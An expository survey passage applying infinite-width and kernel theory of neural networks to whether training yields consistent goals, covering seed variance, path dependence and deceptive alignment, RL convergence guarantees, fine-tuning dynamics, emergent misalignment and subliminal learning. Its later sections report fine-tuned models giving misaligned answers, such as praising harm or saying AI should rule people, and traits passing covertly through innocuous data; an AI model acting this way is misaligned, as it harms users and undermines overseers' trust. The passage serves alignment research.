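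This is still weak evidence against the limit. Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width and don't mention µP scaling, so their networks may not have been approaching a feature-learning limit. Also, a network that can't add longer numbers lacks an ability, rather than applying its skill to another goal.

A repeat of the question-forming experiment used 80 seeds and varied the networks' depth while keeping the width at 512. With three layers, the scores formed one cluster around 70%, because most of the networks applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The more capable networks differed more across seeds because they could follow either rule consistently. Goals could show the same pattern, with weak agents all behaving in a similar muddled way and stronger ones pursuing clear but different objectives.

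### Larger language models

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from the open Pythia family at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five random seeds per size. They measured how much the runs' next-token predictions differed. The runs became very similar early on, when their predictions reflected little more than how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though every run was still improving. Later, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, while runs of the smallest ended about as different as they had started.

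These results support the claim that training runs agree more as models get larger, but they don't separate the effect of width from other aspects of size. The averages also hide that the runs disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the beginning. If unusual situations resemble rare tokens in this respect, agreement on typical text is weak evidence that runs will agree in those situations.

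*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs, with different seeds, of a much larger model with 3 billion parameters. Their average scores on a set of standard tests were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. On a grammar test, however, the scores varied by 1.6 points, and the measured effect of first training on artificial sequences ranged from $-0.3$ to $+0.9$. This experiment also used one width, and three runs are too few to reveal clusters.

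*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of whether repeated training runs generalize alike. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers of width 128 on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw coordinates, so they had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using either four cities in the Americas or four elsewhere. The final test mixed the two groups.

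The pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best, so the loss was a poor guide to which runs would do well. Exchanging the initial weights and data orders of ten runs showed that a good result depended on the particular combination rather than on either alone.

The difference came from the models' internal representations. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy a good model's internal representation, the poor models' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to about 28%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. This is good experimental support for Yang and Hu's point that a network's behaviour does not determine how it will respond to further training.

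Yang and Park also fine-tuned models from ten pretraining runs at each of two Pythia sizes on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of those facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. The larger models did better, but their scores were no closer together. Like the addition tests, these tests measure how well a model generalizes and can't show which of two goals it learned.

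### The path-dependence debate

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, explains why this matters for alignment. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, repeated runs give similar results and the order in which a network learns things doesn't matter. We can then compare possible final solutions directly, for example by their simplicity, and reason from a prior. If path dependence is high, we have to work out what the network learns first, because early features can remove the gradient that would have produced others, as happened when the shortcut suppressed XOR.

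High and low path dependence each have advantages for safety. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is more likely to remain valid and an early intervention can have lasting effects, but two laboratories using slightly different procedures might train models with different goals. If it is low, results should carry over between laboratories, but late changes in training could invalidate earlier checks.

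Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* analyses the two cases separately because the evidence does not settle which is right. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* adds that arguments about the path training takes may be irrelevant. If training would strongly favor one kind of model over another in a direct comparison, it might produce that kind regardless of which came first.

One commenter on Hubinger and Hebbar's post would bet on almost no path dependence in most current designs, since so many results replicate. Another pointed out that components for continuing repeated sequences form at about the same stage of training across a range of model sizes. Other commenters cited large differences between seeds in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as evidence for path dependence. One argued that the amount of path dependence probably varies between training procedures, and that developers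 could choose a procedure partly for this reason. Hubinger and Hebbar agreed, which seems right because Qin and colleagues could make their runs much more or less consistent by changing the data.

Reasoning from a prior can be valid even if different seeds produce different results. If networks were random draws from all the functions that fit the data, as in the work of Mingard and colleagues, individual runs would differ, but the odds of each result would be fixed in advance. A prior could correctly predict, for example, that 70% of agents will seek the coin. To show that training history affects these odds, an experiment would have to change something the prior ignores, such as the order of the data, and find that the odds change. Yang and Park's exchange of data orders shows that the order affects individual runs, but it does not show that the order changes the odds.

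Agreement between seeds also doesn't mean that the path training takes is irrelevant. In the feature-learning limit every run is identical, but we generally have to follow training step by step to find out where it ends. Hubinger and Hebbar leave open whether consistency between runs and consistency over time are opposites. This limit shows that they needn't be, because all runs could switch to a different cue at the same moment.

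### Whether representations converge

A popular argument for low path dependence is that as different networks get larger, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. This idea, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, dates from 2024. Simon and colleagues cite representations shared across models as evidence that a general theory of deep learning is possible.

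Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of the evidence comes from the way researchers measure similarity. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks respond to the same set of inputs. For unrelated random representations of width $d$ on $m$ inputs, it comes to approximately

$$\frac{d}{m+d}.$$

For unrelated representations of 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.09 at width 100 and 0.5 at width 1,000. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the scores further, especially in deeper models, which have more pairs. Measures based on whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours are inflated much less. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, chance agreement is about 1% at any width.

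Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance by repeatedly shuffling which inputs they paired together. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion, finding that after correction, models also agree on which inputs are related across the whole dataset, but much less on exact distances.

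Both papers therefore support some convergence in which things models treat as related, but much less in how far apart models place them. These distances could matter for goals, because two agents might both represent the coin and the wall as separate objects but give them different strengths, and we saw that small differences in strength can decide which cue a network follows. The papers also compare models trained on different data, and do not test whether repeated runs of the same design become more alike as width increases.

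### The missing experiment

A direct test would train many seeds at each of several widths and score them on inputs where two goals lead to different behavior. Nobody appears to have done this. Zhao and colleagues varied width with hundreds of seeds, but they tested an ability rather than a goal. Their experiment with two competing rules varied depth, not width. A natural next step would be to repeat that experiment at five or six widths, using µP and keeping depth and data fixed. Running the CoinRun test suggested in the previous section with many seeds at each width would be harder but more relevant.

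If 30% of runs follow the wrong rule, an estimate of that share from 200 seeds would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points, while one from 10 seeds could be off by nearly 30. Training 200 seeds seems feasible, since the addition experiment alone involved 1,400 runs at different widths, each taking up to six hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers should record which rule's answer each network gives and how strongly it prefers that answer. If the deterministic limit is a good guide, the preferences should form one cluster whose variance falls to a quarter whenever the width quadruples. If they instead form two clusters that persist as width grows, with a stable share of runs in each, researchers could use small models to estimate the odds of each goal but not to predict which one a particular large model has. If the shares kept changing with width, even the odds would be hard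 to forecast.

Giving half the runs at each width the same data order would also help, because it would separate the effect of the data order from that of the initial weights. Testing every network at several points in training could reveal an unstable balance, in which wide networks generalize alike for a while and then diverge.

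## What the theory says about reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Most limit theorems concern supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct output, whereas the CoinRun agent learned from reward. Language models first learn to predict text, which is similar to supervised learning. Developers then fine-tune them on selected examples and on ratings of their answers, and many researchers expect these later stages to shape a model's goals the most. A few limit theorems cover reinforcement learning, and a simple linear theory describes some kinds of fine-tuning fairly well.

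### Learning values in the lazy limit

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. After each step, temporal-difference learning changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big[Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a),$$

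where $r$ is the reward just received and $(s',a')$ are the next state and action. The bracket compares the network's estimate with a slightly better-informed one made a moment later. Because the target contains the network's own estimate, this rule is not gradient descent on any loss, and with nonlinear networks it can diverge.

*Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a wide enough lazy network avoids this problem. For a network with one hidden layer of width $m$ and $T$ training steps, the paper bounds the average squared difference between the network's values and those its linear approximation would settle on. The bound is of order $1/\sqrt T + m^{-1/4}$, so halving the second term requires a network 16 times as wide.

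The average in this theorem weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, so the theorem does not limit the error in states the policy never visits. A network that assigned high value to the wall, as the CoinRun agent's did, could satisfy the theorem just as well as one that assigned high value to the coin.

Q-learning, which replaces $Q(s',a')$ with the value of the best available action, needs a further assumption about how the agent explores. The assumption is roughly that if two value functions nearly agree on the actions the agent tries while exploring, they also nearly agree on the value of the best action in each state. Cai and colleagues call this assumption strong and say they know of no weaker one in the literature.

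### Policy gradients and near-optimal reward

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they have high values. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse a pair of lazy networks, one of which chooses actions while the other estimates their values. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when episodes start as they do in training, and let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy. For a variant called natural policy gradient, they prove that the best policy found in $T$ rounds of improvement satisfies, on average,

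$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\ \le\ C\,\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $C$ is a constant. The proof requires a width that grows like $T^6$. Even if all the constants were one, 100 rounds would require a width of $10^{12}$.

The theorem also assumes that the agent visits the right states. If $\nu_*(s)$ is how often the best policy visits state $s$, and $\nu_i(s)$ is how often the agent visits it in round $i$, then

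$$\sum_s \frac{\nu_*(s)^2}{\nu_i(s)}$$

must stay below a fixed bound in every round. Suppose the best policy spends 10% of its time in a part of the game where the agent spends only 0.1%. That part contributes $0.1^2/0.001=10$ to the sum. If the agent never goes there, the sum is infinite and the theorem does not apply. The assumption is standard in this literature, but it leaves out much of what makes exploration hard.

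In CoinRun, $J$ is the same for a coin-seeker and a right-runner, so either both satisfy the theorem's conclusion or neither does. The assumption about visits doesn't distinguish them, because no policy, not even the best one, encounters a moved coin during training. $\nu_*$ is therefore zero on levels with a moved coin, and those levels drop out of the sum.

We can extend the guarantee to new levels if they sometimes occur in training. From any starting state, a policy earns at most as much as the best policy, so its shortfall is never negative. If no starting state is more than $k$ times as common in the new setting as in training, then

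$$\text{shortfall in the new setting}\ \le\ k\times\text{shortfall in training}.$$

Suppose one training level in a thousand has a moved coin, and every level in the new setting does. Then $k=1{,}000$, and a training shortfall of 0.0001 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 in the new setting. We would need about $10^8$ rounds to guarantee a training shortfall that small using the bound above, even if its constants were one. If no training level has a moved coin, $k$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

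### The same guarantee with moving features

Results in the mean-field limit have much the same form, although the hidden units can now move. Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, add a bonus of strength $\tau$ for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. For a single decision with rewards $r(a)$, the best policy is then

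$$\pi^*(a)\propto e^{r(a)/\tau}.$$

Agazzi and Lu prove that if training with an entropy bonus converges at all, it converges to the policy that maximizes reward plus the bonus. With two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and a bonus weight of $\tau=0.2$, that policy chooses the better action 99.3% of the time. As in Chizat and Bach's theorem for supervised learning, the initial neurons must cover the space of possible neurons thoroughly. The network must also be able to approximate any function. The proof does not show how fast training converges, and it assumes steps so small that the randomness of individual episodes averages out.

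The bonus makes the best policy unique only in states that the agent visits with positive probability, so it doesn't determine whether the agent learns to seek the coin or the wall if the coin never moves in training. If levels with moved coins could occur in training, the best policy would be to seek the coin, but the data would then already distinguish the two goals.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, prove a mean-field counterpart of the result on values. With an output multiplier $\alpha$ and training time $T$, the smallest average squared error reached during training is at most

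$$\frac{D}{2(1-\gamma)T}+\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha},$$

where $D$ measures how far the ideal distribution of neurons is from the initial one. Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 halves the second term. But the distribution of neurons can differ from its starting point by only about $1/\alpha^2$, so the same change cuts the permitted movement to a quarter. The guarantee is therefore tightest when features move least.

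Finite networks have an additional error of about $Be^{BT}/\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithms, where $B$ is a constant and $m$ is the width. If $B=1$ and $T=10$, the width must be nearly 500 million for this error to fall to one. Practical networks work at far smaller widths, so these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. This error is also an average over the states in the training distribution.

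### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has useful features, and it often uses little data. The weights may therefore move so little that the network's linear approximation around its pretrained weights remains accurate. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if each step changes the output almost linearly and the gradients stay close to their pretrained values. The change in the output at any input $x$ is then

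$$f_t(x)-f_{t-1}(x)\approx-\eta\,\chi_t\,\Theta_0(x,x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the training input at step $t$, $\chi_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output there, and $\Theta_0$ is the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights. For the early stage of training with Adam, they derive a similar formula that uses only the signs of one input's gradients.

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" proves that kernel behaviour occurs in the infinite-width limit if $\chi$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, goes to zero in that limit before fine-tuning begins. This means that a sufficiently wide pretrained model must already be able to do the task. A suitable prompt can make this plausible. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The task then resembles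 the missing-word problems on which the model trained.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Kernel regression with the empirical NTK came close to real fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and on 8 of these the training also showed kernel behaviour. The following accuracies are for 64 examples per class and plain stochastic gradient descent.

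| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Whether a sentence is subjective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| The topic of a news story (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| What type of answer a question asks for (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which may explain why the kernel did so badly. On several other tasks, leaving out the prompt widened the gap from at most 3 points to as much as 16.

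Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds for kernel behaviour by hand, and these were fairly generous. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel could change by up to twice its original size and still count as fixed. The experiments also covered only one small model and small datasets. Still, the results support linear theory much more than the results for training from scratch do.

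They are not good evidence for the lazy limit as a theory of goals, though. The kernel comes from pretraining rather than random initialization, so it depends on what the model has already learned. We can calculate such a kernel for very simple networks using the infinite-width theory of transfer learning, but for a language model we have to measure it.

The theorem's condition is also most likely to fail in the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose developers fine-tune a well-behaved model on harmful answers that it initially gives a 1% probability. With the usual loss, $\chi$ is $-0.99$, which is close to its maximum magnitude. Such fine-tuning might still be nearly linear, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

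### How one update spreads to other answers

Even if the kernel changes during training, a linear approximation can describe a single small step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this to study how training on one example changes a model's answers to other prompts. If the model trains on prompt $x_u$, the log probabilities of its responses to another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

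$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u).$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of each response. In ordinary fine-tuning, it equals the model's probability for each response, with one subtracted for the correct response. $K$ is the empirical NTK between the two prompts, and it determines how much of the effect of training on one prompt carries over to the other. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities, keeping the total probability at one.

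For example, suppose a model chooses among "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Wellington". Asked for the capital of Australia, it gives them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and we train it to answer "Canberra". Then $-G$ is $(0.5,-0.4,-0.1)$. Suppose $K$ multiplies each entry of $-G$ by the same number, and that this number times the learning rate is 0.2. The three cities' scores when the model is asked for the capital of New Zealand then change by 0.10, −0.08 and −0.02. If the model initially gave "Canberra" a 10% chance there, it now gives it 11.2%, so training on the correct answer about Australia has made a wrong answer about New Zealand more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this mechanism may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another.

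The same formula covers a step of policy gradient if we multiply $G$ by how much better than expected the action turned out. A reward for moving right on an ordinary CoinRun level therefore makes the agent more likely to move right on a level with a moved coin, to the extent that the two screens are similar under the kernel. Unlike the convergence theorems, the formula predicts changes in behavior in states that the agent never visits. But it covers only one step, and we would have to measure the kernel again as training changed it.

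*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the method to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning for language models in which the model generates new training responses at every iteration. It derives a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before the weights change.

### Why preferred answers can become less likely

Ren and Sutherland also apply the decomposition to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO is meant to make the preferred response more likely, but researchers had noticed that running it for too long makes both responses less likely.

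For example, suppose a model gives 90% probability to its most likely answer, 9% to the one people prefer, and 1% to the one they reject. A training step that only pushes down the rejected answer raises every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability. With a step size of one, the scores change by $+0.90$, $+0.09$ and $-0.99$, and the new probabilities are about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The preferred answer loses more than half its probability even though the step raised its score. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

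DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. If each answer were a single token with an independent score, the two pushes together would always make the preferred answer more likely. But real answers contain many tokens, and each token's scores depend on the tokens before it, so the downward push on the rejected answer can affect parts of the preferred answer where no equal upward push cancels it.

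*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model already distinguishes from the preferred response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, which implies that an optimizer that penalizes curvature should reduce the problem. The decomposition explained the original observation after the fact, but experiments can test the new advice about which pairs to avoid or which optimizer to use.

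### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers praised harmful acts or said that AI should rule over people. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

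It also occurs with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The linear account offers a natural explanation for why fine-tuning a model to give harmful advice on one topic can make its advice on other topics more harmful. Suppose that moving the weights in one direction makes the advice more harmful on every topic, with strength 2, and that each topic also has a separate direction that affects only that topic, with strength 1. The kernel between two finance questions is then $2^2+1^2=5$, and between a finance question and a medical one it is $2^2=4$. Fine-tuning that shifts the financial advice by one unit therefore shifts the medical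 advice by 4/5 of a unit. The model could learn to give bad financial advice without changing its medical advice, but its weights would have to move about 1.7 times as far. Kernel regression finds the solution that moves the weights least, which in this example changes the advice on both topics.

Later experiments support this picture. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to give bad advice in only one area by penalizing changes in their behaviour elsewhere. The narrow solution needed larger weight changes than the broad one to reach the same loss, and was less stable when the researchers disturbed the weights.

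In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to steer training towards other solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong cases where the model behaved better on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the test questions, as we would expect if both relied on a shared direction.

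The experiment on Llama also supports the assumption of fixed features. Researchers took the direction that represents honesty in the original model and added it to the misaligned model's activations. This raised the honesty score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the original model's score, which suggests that fine-tuning had left the feature in place. However, the rate of misaligned answers fell only to about 21 to 24%, so the honesty direction explains only part of the change.

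But all of this fits the linear account after the fact. The account doesn't explain why the kernel between insecure code and questions about AI should be large, and the effect surprised most researchers. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared. The formula can fit this result because the kernel depends on the prompt as well as the answer, but it could have fit the opposite result too.

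The simplest version of the account also seems to fail. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) analyzes preference training when only the last layer learns. In that case, training on one pair of answers affects another pair only if they share a response token. Flawed code and a speech about ruling humanity share few relevant tokens, so the connection between them presumably comes from earlier layers.

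A real prediction would require measuring the kernel between the training prompts and many test questions before fine-tuning, then checking whether the answers change most on the questions with the largest kernel entries. The closest result so far is another finding by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, that the model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining. But the relationship is statistical and does not test the kernel formula.

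### Subliminal learning

The linear account leads to a more specific claim about subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data never mention cats, but a "student" model trained on them sometimes acquires the obsession, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one of the original experiments, which used owls, training raised the share of answers naming the owl as the favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

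Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher takes one small step $\varepsilon d$ in the direction $d$ that most quickly strengthens some trait. If $J(x)$ is the table of slopes of the network's outputs at input $x$, the teacher's outputs change by about $\varepsilon J(x)d$. A student that takes one small step towards these outputs, with squared error as its loss, moves by

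$$\Delta\theta=\eta\varepsilon\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\varepsilon\sum_x\|J(x)\,d\|^2\ \ge 0.$$

To a first approximation, the student can't move away from the trait, whatever inputs it trains on. In an exactly linear network, this holds throughout training.

A network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the number output depends only on the first weight, while the trait depends on the sum of both. The teacher raises each weight by 0.1, which raises the number output by 0.1 and the trait by 0.2. A student with the same starting weights that copies the number output raises its first weight by 0.1, so its trait rises by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's. If a student starts from different weights, where the trait depends on the second weight minus the first, copying the same numbers still raises its first weight by 0.1,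 but this lowers its trait by 0.1.

The theorem therefore predicts that subliminal learning needs a shared starting point, and the experiments largely support this. The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also trained a small digit classifier on images of random noise to imitate a teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits. The student then recognized more than half of real handwritten digits, but only if it and the teacher had started from the same weights.

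The theorem falls well short of explaining the experiments with language models. It gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be negligible. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher can acquire its obsession from a prompt, which leaves the weights as they were. To apply the theorem in that case, we would have to assume that the prompt acts like a small change in the weights. Finally, the theorem covers a single step, while fine-tuning takes many. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which gives a kernel-based account of subliminal learning, cites an experimental study on handwritten digits that attributes the effect over many steps to gradients that stay aligned.

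Comparing fine-tuning methods may provide a better test. Many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains much smaller matrices that add to them. Malladi and colleagues prove that if ordinary fine-tuning with plain gradient descent follows the kernel, LoRA follows nearly the same kernel, provided the added matrices are large enough. Subliminal learning should then appear with or without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it depends on LoRA. If that is right, either the added matrices are too small for the theorem to apply, or the optimizer matters, or the training is not close to linear. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, but OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes these models, so those results cannot distinguish among the three explanations.
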